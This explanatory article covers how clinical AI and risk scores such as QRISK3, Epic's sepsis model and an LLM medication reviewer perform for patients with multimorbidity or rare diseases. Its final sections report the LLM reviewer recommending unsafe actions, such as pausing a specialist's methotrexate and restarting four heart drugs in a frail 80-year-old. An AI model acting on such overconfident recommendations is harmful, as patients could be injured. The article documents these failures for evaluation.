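# How accurately clinical AI performs for patients with several conditions or a rare disease

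## Multimorbidity, rare disease and the measures of accuracy

A clinical decision support system is software that uses information about a patient to give a health professional something to act on, such as a probability, a list of possible diagnoses or a warning about a drug. Some of these systems are short equations that a doctor could calculate by hand. Others are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and answer in text. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates part of this software as medical devices. Its guidance on which software it regulates, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), covers tools that offer recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.

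An evaluation of such a system often produces a single average for everyone in the test. A doctor cannot tell from this how well the software performs for a patient with five illnesses or a rare disease. The non-binding guidance recommends that developers describe their validation results in enough detail for a clinician to identify groups in which performance is untested or highly variable.

The systems do three different jobs. A risk score estimates the probability of a future event. FDA gives the example of software that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. A diagnostic system suggests what the patient already has, usually as a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms and test results. Many diagnostic systems for rare diseases work from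 phenotype terms, which are coded signs, symptoms or test findings. The terms usually come from a shared vocabulary, the Human Phenotype Ontology, so that "small head" and "microcephaly" count as the same finding. A treatment reviewer checks a patient's drugs against the rest of the record. One check in the guidance is an alert that a patient with asthma should not receive a non-selective beta-blocker, a heart and blood-pressure drug that can also narrow the airways.

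### Patients with several conditions

The beta-blocker alert makes sense only for someone with two conditions, one that is a reason to prescribe the drug and one that is a reason not to. *Adoption of Clinical Decision Support in Multimorbidity* (Fraccaro, 2015) gives the history of two terms for this situation, comorbidity and multimorbidity. Comorbidity, as defined in 1970, means any condition a patient has besides the index disease, which is the one under study. Multimorbidity means two or more long-term conditions in one person, with none treated as the index disease. Researchers measure comorbidity burden, or how much other disease a patient has, by counting conditions or using a weighted score. The best-known weighted score is the Charlson index, which gives each disease on a list points according to how strongly it predicts death. Diabetes, for instance, gets one point, and a cancer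 that has spread gets six.

Guidelines mostly deal with one disease at a time, and their combined advice can be unsuitable for a patient with several. Fraccaro cites an exercise in which Boyd and colleagues applied the guidelines for five common conditions to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman. The resulting regimen was potentially harmful and included 12 medicines in 19 daily doses, plus 14 other tasks such as diets, exercises and tests.

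Estimates of how many people have multimorbidity vary widely, partly because studies check for different numbers of conditions. *Global and regional prevalence of multimorbidity in the adult population* (Chowdhury, Das and colleagues, 2023) pooled 126 studies from 54 countries and estimated the prevalence at 37.2% of adults, and at 51.0% in studies of people aged 60 and over. The individual studies' estimates ranged from 4.0% to 92.8%. Studies that looked for five to nine conditions found multimorbidity in 25.0% of people on average, while those that looked for 20 or more found it in about 45%.

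In the United States, 51.4% of adults and 78.8% of those aged 65 and over had multiple chronic conditions in 2023, according to *Trends in Multiple Chronic Conditions Among US Adults, By Life Stage* (Watson, Wiltz and colleagues, 2025). Its list of 12 conditions includes obesity and high cholesterol, which probably helps explain why 27.1% of adults under 35 also had more than one. On any of the broader lists, though, it is unusual for an older patient to have only one condition.

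### Patients with a rare disease

In Europe, a disease is considered rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000. The American definition is looser because a 1983 law set the limit at 200,000 people nationwide, then 86 per 100,000. An ultra-rare disease affects fewer than 1 person in a million.

Each rare disease has few patients, but there are thousands of these diseases. In *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019) added up the figures in Orphanet, a European catalogue that then described 6,172 rare diseases, and estimated that 3.5% to 5.9% of the population has one, or 263 to 446 million people worldwide. They consider this conservative because it excludes rare cancers, infections and every disease without usable data. A 2026 analysis, *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet*, puts the share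 in that country at 4.8%, but it uses the same catalogue and so adds little independent support.

Patients with rare diseases are spread very unevenly across those diseases. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues found that 84.5% of the diseases they analysed affect fewer than 1 person in a million, while the 149 diseases with a prevalence of 1 to 5 per 10,000 account for roughly four in five patients. The same software may therefore score very differently depending on how a test's cases are chosen. Ultra-rare diseases dominate a test that takes one case from each disease in the catalogue, whereas most patients in a test that takes them as they arrive at a clinic will have one of the more common rare diseases.

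### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a system reads the records of 1,000 patients and flags those it classifies as having any rare disease, so that a specialist can investigate further. Fifty of the 1,000 (5%) actually have one, which is within the range that Nguengang Wakap and colleagues estimated.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a rare disease | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Has no rare disease | 20 | 930 | 950 |
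| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have a condition, and a test flags 20 of those 50 and 20 of the other 950. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 20 of 50, or 40%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, here 930 of 950, or 98%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 20 of 40, or 50%. It changes with prevalence, the share of the population that has the condition at a given time.

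Overall accuracy counts every correct answer equally. The system is right about 20 patients with a rare disease and 930 without one, so its accuracy is 950 in 1,000, or 95%, although it misses 30 of the 50 people it was meant to find. A program that flagged nobody would also be 95% accurate. For a single disease with a prevalence of 1 in 2,000, that program would be 99.95% accurate. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, warns about such misleadingly high accuracy in screening for rare conditions.

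The same arithmetic applies when the small group is unrelated to the disease in question. Suppose the 50 are patients with six or more long-term conditions, and the task is a medication review. If the system gets 20 of their reviews right, and 930 of the other 950, its accuracy is again 95%.

Most systems compute a risk for each patient and flag those above some threshold. Discrimination measures how well those risks rank patients. It is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Papers report it as the C-index, the c-statistic or the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which are the same quantity for a yes-or-no outcome. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the ranking is perfect.

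The table allows a rough version of the calculation, with the flag standing in for a risk:

- There are 50 × 950 = 47,500 ways to pair a patient who has a rare disease with one who does not.
- In 20 × 930 = 18,600 of these pairs, only the patient with the disease has a flag, so the order is right.
- In 30 × 20 = 600 pairs the order is wrong.
- The other 28,300 pairs are ties, and each tie counts as half.

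The C-index is therefore (18,600 + 14,150) / 47,500, or 0.69. For comparison, Simard, Rahme and colleagues (2024), in *Multimorbidity prevalence and health outcome prediction*, reached about 0.80 when they predicted death within a year among 1.4 million people over 65 in Quebec. They used only age, sex, neighbourhood deprivation and whether the person had at least three of 20 listed conditions.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Half of the 40 flagged patients turned out to have a rare disease, so the software would have been well calibrated for these patients if it had given each of them a risk of 50%. A risk of 80% for each would have been far too high, but the C-index would be the same because the order of the patients would not have changed. *Calibration*, a paper on medical prediction models, describes calibration as an aspect of performance that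 researchers often overlook. It matters most where doctors start a treatment above a set level of risk.

A system that names diseases needs another measure, because its answer is a ranked list. Recall at k (Hit@k in some papers) is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k suggestions. If the right disease is first for 15 of the 50 patients and in the first five for 25, recall at 1 is 30% and recall at 5 is 50%. Under recall at 1, a correct diagnosis in second place counts as a failure, even though a doctor who reads the whole list might well act on it.

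### Why a group can score lower

When a system does worse for the 50 patients than for the 950, there are at least four possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The model may have learned too little about such patients. Developers can collect few training cases of a disease that affects fewer than one person in a million, and for some diseases they have none. In their review, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that MINT, a language model further trained for diagnosis, reached a recall at 1 of 47.6% on diseases in its training set and 7.0% on diseases outside it. The unseen diseases may also have been harder to diagnose. But a system that looked up reference material as it worked got 13.8% on them, so at least part of MINT's shortfall came from missing knowledge. Data leakage can hide this weakness.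 If the test cases, or text about them, were in the training data, a model may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out.

A well-trained model can still fail if the patient's record lacks relevant information. Isaac, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in multimorbidity estimates due to clinical coding*, studied 7.2 million adults in England who had at least two long-term conditions according to their combined general practice and hospital records. The general practice records alone showed at least two conditions for 92.3% of them, and the hospital records alone for 63.2%. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the hospital figure fell to 43%. A system that uses only hospital data would therefore count more than a third of these people as having one condition or none, and further training would not restore the missing diagnoses.

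The share of people found to have multimorbidity also depends on how many years of records researchers search. In the Quebec data, Simard and colleagues found two or more of 31 conditions in 14% of people when they searched one year of records, 58% with ten years and 69% with twenty. However, a longer search can count illnesses that have since gone away.

Accuracy can also fall because a system has more chances to make a mistake when a patient has several conditions, even if it is no worse at recognising any one of them. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of getting each condition right, whoever the patient is. If the errors are independent, it gets everything right for 90% of patients with one condition, 81% of those with two and 59% of those with five. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true decline could be gentler. The drop is steepest under exact-set recovery, the share of patients for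 whom a system names all the conditions present and no others. On that measure, correctly naming four of a patient's five conditions counts the same as naming none.

Finally, the C-index can change with the mix of patients, even when the model makes no avoidable mistakes. A model that predicts everyone's true risk exactly would have a C-index of 0.73 in a population where half the people have a risk of 2% and the other half 20%. Among patients with several conditions, the same model would have a C-index of 0.57 if half had a risk of 20% and the other half 30%. These patients' risks are closer together, so chance plays a much larger part in who falls ill first.

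Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, make the general point that even the best possible predictor, with unlimited and representative data, should be expected to score differently in groups whose patients differ. They tested the theory on simulations and on US census survey data about income and health insurance, split by race and ethnicity. The evidence is therefore not clinical, but the mathematics applies however the groups are defined.

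Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the whole population so that its mix of patients matches the subgroup's, then comparing the scores again. If the gap closes, the difference in mix accounts for it. But they also point out that a badly fitted model can pass this check as easily as a good one. Telling whether the model is weak or the patients are hard to assess requires a further comparison, such as testing a second system on the same patients.

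## Risk scores in patients with several conditions

QRISK3 is an equation that general practitioners in the UK use to estimate a patient's risk of a first heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. In England and Wales, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends using it to help decide who needs a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The usual threshold is a predicted risk of 10%. The equation uses age, sex, ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation, blood pressure, weight, cholesterol, smoking, family history and about a dozen conditions and drugs, including diabetes, chronic kidney disease and migraine. It leaves out cancer, chronic lung disease and dementia, which all count towards the Charlson index.

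A team based mainly at the University of Dundee externally validated QRISK3, meaning they tested it on patients whose records were not used to build it. The results first appeared in 2021, and Guthrie (2024) reports them in full for the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research. The team used general practice records linked to hospital and death records for 1,484,597 women and 1,420,176 men aged 25 to 84. None had cardiovascular disease or a previous statin prescription at the start. Between 2004 and March 2016, 42,451 of the women and 53,066 of the men had a first cardiovascular event, meaning coronary heart disease, a stroke caused by a clot or a "mini-stroke". Median follow-up was only five years, so the ten-year rates depend heavily on the minority of patients who were followed for that long.

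The researchers also gave each patient a Charlson score, leaving out the cardiovascular diseases on the Charlson list because nobody in the study had one at the start. *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* (Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in a random third of the cohort, about 80% of women and 83% of men scored 0, and only about 1% scored 3 or more.

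| Patients | C-index, women | C-index, men |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.865 | 0.834 |
| Charlson score 0 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| Charlson score 1 | 0.846 | 0.829 |
| Charlson score 2 | 0.789 | 0.728 |
| Charlson score 3 or more | 0.744 | 0.695 |
| Aged 25–44 | 0.758 | 0.757 |
| Aged 45–64 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Aged 65–74 | 0.641 | 0.612 |
| Aged 75–84 | 0.611 | 0.585 |

QRISK3 correctly ranks about 86 of every 100 pairs of women with a Charlson score of 0, compared with about 74 of every 100 pairs with a score of 3 or more. The groups are large enough to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Women with no recorded comorbidity make up four-fifths of the total, so the figure for all women is almost the same as theirs.

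Some of the error may come from missing data in the patients' records. Livingstone and colleagues report that the cholesterol ratio was missing for about 85% of patients, and that fewer than one in ten had complete values for weight, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking. The team filled the gaps with statistical estimates, so a doctor who collects the actual values before using QRISK3 might get somewhat more accurate results.

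### Deaths from other causes

A competing risk is an event that prevents the one a model is meant to predict. Death from another cause is an example, since a person who dies of cancer next year cannot have a heart attack in five years' time. Competing risks matter most for patients who are old or have several serious conditions.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, the hazard of a cardiovascular event is 2% a year and the hazard of death from other causes is 8% a year. A hazard is the rate of an event among people who are still alive and have not yet had it.

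- A calculation that ignores the other deaths gives a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 1 − e^(−0.02 × 10), or 18.1%. That is 181 people.
- A calculation that counts them starts from the combined hazard of 10% a year. Over ten years, 1 − e^(−0.10 × 10), or 63.2%, have a cardiovascular event or die of something else. Two in every ten of these first events are cardiovascular, so the cardiovascular risk is 12.6%, or 126 people. The other 506 die of something else first.

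For a fitter group with the same cardiovascular hazard but a 0.5% hazard of other death, the two methods give 18.1% and 17.7%, so the choice of method makes little difference.

The developers of QRISK3 used the first kind of calculation. It treats patients who die of other causes like patients who move to another practice, and assumes they would have gone on to have heart attacks at the same rate as everyone still in the data. The result correctly estimates the risk a patient would face if nothing else could kill them, but doctors deciding on treatment need the actual risk. If a statin cuts cardiovascular risk by a quarter, they would have to treat about 22 people to prevent one event at a risk of 18.1%, but about 32 at 12.6%.

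In the QRISK3 cohort, about a fifth of people aged 75 to 84 died of non-cardiovascular causes during follow-up, compared with about 0.5% of those aged 25 to 44. When Guthrie's team ignored non-cardiovascular deaths in calculating observed rates, calibration in the whole population was very good, although predictions for patients with comorbidity were somewhat too low. When the team counted these deaths, predictions were too high overall and in every age group from 45 up. Among patients with high Charlson scores, predictions were still too low at the lower end of predicted risk and much too high at the upper end.

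These two errors probably have different causes. The equation omits several diseases in the Charlson index, some of which may raise cardiovascular risk, and this could explain the underprediction. The overprediction appeared or grew when the team counted competing deaths.

Exaggerated risk scores may do limited practical harm. Guthrie points out that the exaggeration is greatest in people who would clearly benefit from treatment anyway. A patient with a predicted risk of 40% and a true risk of 30% is above the 10% threshold either way. In the report's economic model, statins were still cost-effective for almost everyone after deaths from other causes were included.

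The choice of model matters more for patients closer to the threshold. Livingstone and colleagues built two alternatives to QRISK3 on two-thirds of the cohort and tested them on the remaining third. CRISK uses the same inputs as QRISK3 but directly predicts the share of people who will have a cardiovascular event before they die of another cause. CRISK-CCI adds the Charlson score, which helps to predict deaths from other causes. CRISK-CCI put 14.8% of women above the 10% threshold, compared with 16.1% under QRISK3. For men, the figures were 22.7% and 23.8%. These net changes are small, but many people near the threshold were reclassified. Of the men with a QRISK3 risk between 10% and 12.5%, 43.6% fell below the threshold under CRISK-CCI, and 22.2% of those between 7.5% and 10% rose above it.

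Neither CRISK nor CRISK-CCI was better than QRISK3 at ranking the patients with the most comorbidity. Among women with a Charlson score of 3 or more, the C-index was 0.75 for all three models. Among men it was 0.695 for QRISK3, 0.698 for CRISK and 0.666 for CRISK-CCI. Calibration improved overall, but two accounts of the same data differ on the sickest patients. Livingstone and colleagues write that CRISK-CCI overpredicted least in every Charlson group. Guthrie writes that the three models were broadly the same for women with a score of 3 or more, and that CRISK-CCI overpredicted more than CRISK for men at high predicted risk. The new models also had an advantage because they, unlike QRISK3, came from the same database as the test patients.

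Counting competing deaths does not guarantee good calibration either. QRISK-Lifetime, an older score related to QRISK3, counts them. Another chapter of the same report, *The implications of competing risks and direct treatment disutility* (Guthrie, Rogers and Livingstone, 2024), tests its ten-year predictions on the same data. The predictions were consistently too low for patients with higher comorbidity, and the C-index for those with a Charlson score of 3 or more was 0.724 in women and 0.656 in men.

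The problem is worse for QFracture, a fracture score from the same family. Guthrie reports that it seriously underpredicted fractures in the whole population, partly because its developers left out fractures that appear only in hospital records. Once the team counted competing deaths, QFracture also greatly overpredicted fractures in older people and in high-risk patients with more comorbidity. Competing deaths distort fracture predictions more than cardiovascular ones because cardiovascular disease, unlike fractures, accounts for a large share of all deaths.

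### A narrow range of risk

Better handling of competing deaths left the C-index of the sickest patients almost unchanged. One possible reason is that they are hard to rank, because most of them are already at high risk. The earlier example of a perfect model whose C-index was 0.73 in one population and 0.57 in another is a case of a general rule. If a model gives everyone exactly their true risk, its C-index for a yes-or-no outcome is

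C = ½ + D / (4m(1 − m))

where m is the average risk in the group and D is the average difference between the risks of two people picked at random. Suppose the average risk in a general population is 5% and two random people differ by 5 percentage points on average. The C-index is then 0.76. In a sicker group with an average risk of 20% and an average difference of 10 points, it is 0.66. The risks in the second group are further apart in absolute terms, but they are closer together relative to the average. No model could do better in either group without new information that separates the patients further.

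In the QRISK3 study, the C-index in every age group, including the youngest, is lower than the C-index for everyone. The overall figure is higher because it includes comparisons between people of very different ages, such as a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old, whose risks are easy to tell apart. Those comparisons are absent within an age group. Guthrie describes lower discrimination as expected in subgroups that differ on a strong predictor of the outcome. Patients with high Charlson scores tend to be older, so discrimination is probably lower among them for the same reason.

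Results for single diseases are consistent with this. Among people with type 1 diabetes, which often begins in childhood and so affects people of all ages, the C-index was 0.830 in women and 0.853 in men. It was lower among people with type 2 diabetes, at 0.741 in women and 0.695 in men. However, the analysis excluded more than two thirds of the people with type 2 diabetes, mostly because they already took statins or had cardiovascular disease, so those who remained may be unusual. *Stroke risk in older British men*, by Ahmed, Ambler and colleagues, separately tested QRISK3 and found that it discriminated only weakly between men who would and would not have a stroke, although its calibration for stroke was relatively good. A narrow range of risk among the men would produce this combination.

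A Swedish study of intensive care allows a cleaner test because its outcome was death from any cause, which has no competing deaths. In *Optimized diagnosis-based comorbidity measures for all-cause mortality prediction*, Aronsson Dannewitz, Svennblad and colleagues (2022) used 230,056 admissions from 2006 to 2012, fitting their models to the first five years and testing them on the last two. The most detailed model used age, sex, previous intensive care stays and, for each of 36 categories of disease, how recently and for how long the patient had been in hospital. Its C-index was 0.75 across all 76,715 test admissions and 0.72 in the 28,854 where the patient had previous hospital stays for at least two categories of disease.

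Calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed rates, was largely comparable in the two groups according to the results section, and better in the subgroup according to the discussion. If the model were simply worse for these patients, its calibration should have been worse too. The small drop in the C-index is therefore consistent with a narrower range of risk among them, though the study did not measure how much of the drop this explains.

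The Brier score also got worse in the study, but it has the same weakness. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome, counted as 1 for death and 0 for survival, so lower is better. For a simpler model based on age, sex and severity of illness on admission, the one-year score rose from 0.13 overall to 0.16 in the subgroup. Even a perfect model has a worse Brier score when outcomes are less certain. If everyone in a group has a true risk of 15%, the best possible score is 0.13, and if the true risk is 20%, it is 0.16.

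The Swedish data also provide some evidence that more information would help. The detailed model's advantage over a basic one, which used only age, sex and previous intensive care, was more apparent in the subgroup than in the whole test set, so a patient's history of disease seems to matter more to a prediction when that history is more extensive.

The calibration errors are strong evidence of a fault in QRISK3, because a narrow range of risk among patients cannot make predictions too high. The lower C-index is weak evidence, because a narrow range could cause it. Whatever the cause, the lower C-index means QRISK3 is less helpful to a doctor judging which of two very ill patients is more likely to have a heart attack.

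### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

The same software can also perform differently from one hospital to the next because the patients differ. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In a 2023 research letter, *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Lyons and colleagues studied the model using more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine US hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. It performed worse in hospitals where more of the patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to distinguish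 from the other signs and symptoms of sicker patients.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison was between hospitals, so it does not establish that the errors fell on patients with several conditions. Hospitals that treat many such patients also tend to treat more cancer and sepsis, and nine hospitals are too few to separate these influences.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The second version beat the first at every site, with a C-index between 0.82 and 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. More than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025.

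| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Median stay (days) | C-index, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 1.3 | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.2 | 0.92 |

The C-index was again lower at the two sites with more sepsis, which also had longer stays. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of the encounters lasted about five hours or less, and many of those patients were probably easy to recognise as low-risk. Many easy cases raise the C-index, just as a wide age range does for QRISK3. Wong and colleagues compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, but not by comorbidity, so the question from the nine-hospital study is still unanswered for the new version.

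The alerts are often wrong even when the C-index is high. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis, depending on the site.

The model's measured accuracy also depends heavily on how researchers evaluate it. It produces a new prediction every 15 minutes, but most evaluations use only each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared this method with one that counts every prediction, using data from 31,951 hospitalisations. When they counted every prediction, the C-index fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the positive predictive value from 14.5% to 4%.

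The number of predictions each patient receives matters when comparing hospitals or groups of patients. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the median patient received 93 predictions at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. A patient without sepsis who stays for two weeks has many more chances to get one misleadingly high score than a patient who leaves after five hours. Patients with several conditions often have long stays, so the scoring method may explain part of their apparent disadvantage.

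### Models for particular groups of patients

General models may struggle with some patients, but building separate models for them did not significantly improve predictions in the largest recent study to test the idea. *Ten-year population-based assessment of multimorbidity burden progression in a regional cohort* (Valero-Bover, Monterde and colleagues, 2026) followed adults in Catalonia from 2013 to 2022 and predicted who would move from a low or moderate burden of disease to a high one. It used four methods, from a simple regression to a neural network, and with each method compared models built for people with particular chronic conditions with the general model applied to the same people.

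One likely reason is that the general model's strongest predictor was a measure of each patient's total burden of disease, which QRISK3 doesn't use. The result may not apply to heart attacks or strokes, since the outcome was a rise in the burden of disease itself. The main analysis also covered only the 5.5 million people who survived all ten years, so it left out the competing deaths that made QRISK3 less accurate.

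Some models are built specifically for patients with more than one condition. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Risk prediction models for mortality in patients with multimorbidity*, reviewed 18 studies of models that predict death and calculated a pooled C-index of 0.81 for seven validated models. This figure is not directly comparable with those for QRISK3, which predicts a different outcome. Most of the studies covered specific combinations of conditions, such as tuberculosis with diabetes. Only two covered multimorbidity in general, and their models had a C-index of 0.75 in Spanish patients with multiple chronic conditions and 0.59 in people aged 70 and over who had multimorbidity and took many medicines. Chen and colleagues judged only three of the 18 studies to be at low risk of bias.

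There is not enough evidence to say whether models that predict kidney failure work in patients with multimorbidity. Walker, Day and colleagues (2024), in *Representation of multimorbidity and frailty*, reviewed 97 studies of 121 such models for people with chronic kidney disease. Two of the studies reported how much multimorbidity their participants had, and none tested whether it affected a model's performance. Many participants did have multimorbidity. In the studies that recorded high blood pressure, 67% of participants had it as well as kidney disease, so most had at least two long-term conditions.

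The best-tested of these models is the kidney failure risk equation, which NICE recommends for deciding when to refer a patient to a specialist. Researchers have validated its most common form, which uses four variables, in 36 studies, and its C-index for five-year predictions ranged from 0.57 to 0.96. One of those studies found lower discrimination in people with type 2 diabetes than in people without it, but no equivalent comparison exists for patients with several conditions. Competing deaths are also a concern, because many people with kidney disease die before their kidneys fail. Walker and colleagues found that 68 of the 97 studies did not properly account for them.

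## An AI medication reviewer on NHS patient records

Patients with several conditions usually take several medicines, and the combination needs checking from time to time. In England, a doctor or pharmacist does this in a structured medication review, checking everything the patient takes for interactions, unsuitable doses and drugs the patient no longer needs. Few eligible patients get one. Between April 2020 and September 2022, 13% of 635,698 people aged 65 and over in England had a review, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *SMRs cut prescribing of potentially inappropriate medicines by up to 40%*.

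A language model could make a first pass through many more records. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested one on real patients' records and examined how its mistakes varied with patient complexity. Several of the researchers work for i.AI, a team in the UK government's technology department.

### The patients, the records and the model

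The patients came from a database of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. Each record lists diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays as codes, and the median patient had 666 entries from general practice alone. The data did not include doctors' free-text notes, which often explain why a patient started or stopped a drug.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It has 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The team could run it inside the secure system that held the records. It received each patient's record in date order and had no access to reference works such as the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard UK guide to medicines. For each patient, it listed problems with supporting evidence, answered yes or no on whether anything needed to change, and proposed a specific action.

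A purely random sample would have contained few dangerous prescriptions, so the team selected 300 patients in three groups of 100:

- The first group met at least one of ten prescribing safety indicators, which are rules for spotting known errors, such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma.
- The second met none of them, but resembled the first in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their general practice.
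- The third also met none. The team ran the model on a larger pool of such patients, then randomly chose 50 it had flagged and 50 it had not.

After the team removed 23 patients with inadequate data, one experienced clinician marked the model's output for the remaining 277. The team had considered using the records as the answer key but found them too uninformative. When the codes for a past medication review indicated a problem, 30.8% of medicines changed within three months, compared with 30.2% when the codes indicated no problem.

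### From 100% sensitivity to 46.9% fully correct

The clinician judged that 206 of the 277 patients needed some change to their treatment and 71 did not. The 206 cases were marked at up to three levels, and a case moved to the next level only if the output was fully correct at the previous one.

| Level | Patients assessed | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| The system flags some problem | 206 | 206 (100%) |
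| It identifies all the problems and adds no false ones | 206 | 121 (58.7%) |
| It proposes the right action | 121 | 71 (58.7%) |

Sensitivity was 100% because the system raised at least one concern about every patient who needed a change. However, in 57 cases it listed both real and false problems, and in 28 it listed only real problems but missed others. It identified the problems perfectly for 121 patients, but proposed a partly suitable action for 46 of them and a wrong one for four. The review was therefore fully correct for 71 of 206 patients, or 34%.

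The system also correctly proposed no change for 59 of the 71 patients who needed none, a specificity of 83.1%. Across both groups, its output was fully correct for 130 of 277 patients, or 46.9%.

That percentage depends heavily on the choice of patients. Normand and colleagues used the third group to estimate that about 41.5% of ordinary patients need a change and that the system correctly clears 92.3% of the others. If it still produced a fully correct review for 34% of those who need a change, its output would be fully correct for about 68% of ordinary patients. The figure would be higher only because more of these patients have no medication problem.

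### Lower scores for more complex patients

To compare patients, the team turned the clinician's marks into a score from 0 to 1, with the list of problems and the proposed action counting equally. Suppose the system lists five problems, three of them real, and misses none. Its precision, the share of listed problems that are real, is 0.6, and its recall, the share of real problems it lists, is 1. The list's score is the F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 + 1), or 0.75. If the proposed action is partly correct, it scores 0.5, and the patient's overall score is the average of 0.75 and 0.5, about 0.63.

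The mean score was 0.83 for patients on four or fewer medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. The correlation between score and number of medicines was −0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect one in which the score falls as medicines increase. The correlation was also −0.28 for the number of condition registers a patient was on, which are the lists that general practices keep of their patients with diabetes, asthma and other long-term diseases, and −0.25 for age.

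Age, number of conditions and number of medicines are hard to separate because older people tend to have more conditions and take more medicines for them. The correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.56 to 0.67. Isolating the effect of medicines means comparing people of the same age, with the same number of conditions, who take different numbers of medicines. When the team adjusted statistically for the other two measures, the correlation for medicines shrank to −0.12 and those for age and conditions to −0.08, and none was statistically significant. Any of the three could still matter, but 277 patients were too few to show which. Normand and colleagues interpret all three as signs of a single underlying complexity.

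Age, medicines and conditions together explained only 10% of the variance in scores, so most of the variation was between patients who were about equally complex by these measures. A hospital could not make the system reliable just by limiting it to patients on few medicines, because it made mistakes with them too.

Some of the remaining variation is random. The team ran the system ten times on each patient's unchanged record, and a second language model scored the results against the clinician's findings. The gap between a patient's best and worst scores averaged 0.55.

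### Five kinds of failure

The team found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five kinds.

| Kind of failure | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting with too much confidence | 51 | Pausing a specialist's prescription of methotrexate without consulting the specialist |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old |
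| Misunderstanding how UK care works | 30 | Treating ramipril 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg as a duplicate, when the intended dose was 3.75 mg |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Identifying Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, as an opioid |
| Taking unsafe steps towards the right goal | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive pill before arranging an alternative |

Normand and colleagues class only the 25 wrong facts as factual errors. They call the other 153 contextual, meaning the system failed to apply medical knowledge properly to the patient or the setting. By this classification, contextual errors outnumber factual ones about six to one, so giving the model a drug reference book would fix only a minority of its mistakes.

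The ratio depends on which mistakes count as factual errors, though. The paper itself describes the 30 misunderstandings of UK care as a gap in the model's knowledge. If they count as factual errors, the ratio falls to about two to one.

The design of the test probably caused some of the overconfidence. The system acted before gathering necessary information in 42 of the 51 cases, but it could not ask questions, and its instructions required a specific action and ruled out simply referring the patient to a specialist. The instructions cannot explain all the contextual errors, because the system was told that doctors often combine two tablets to reach a dose and that very frail patients may not need preventive drugs, and it still made mistakes on both points.

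A clinician estimated that if staff had followed the AI's advice without checking it, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure could have caused severe harm.

Factual errors may matter more in smaller models. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on five-choice questions. The two largest correctly answered about half of the questions about what a drug is for. On contraindications (conditions in which a patient should not take a drug), no model scored above 27.2%, and guessing would score 20%. One likely reason is that contraindications appear less often in ordinary text. Wikipedia mentioned 40 of the 600 contraindications tested, compared with 101 of 600 approved uses.

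### The frail 80-year-old

One of the patients was an 80-year-old woman with coronary heart disease, heart failure and chronic kidney disease. Her record listed a frailty index of 0.33 (she had about a third of the health problems on a standard list) and a mortality risk of 69%. Nine months earlier she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker. The system treated each missing drug as an oversight and recommended restarting all four.

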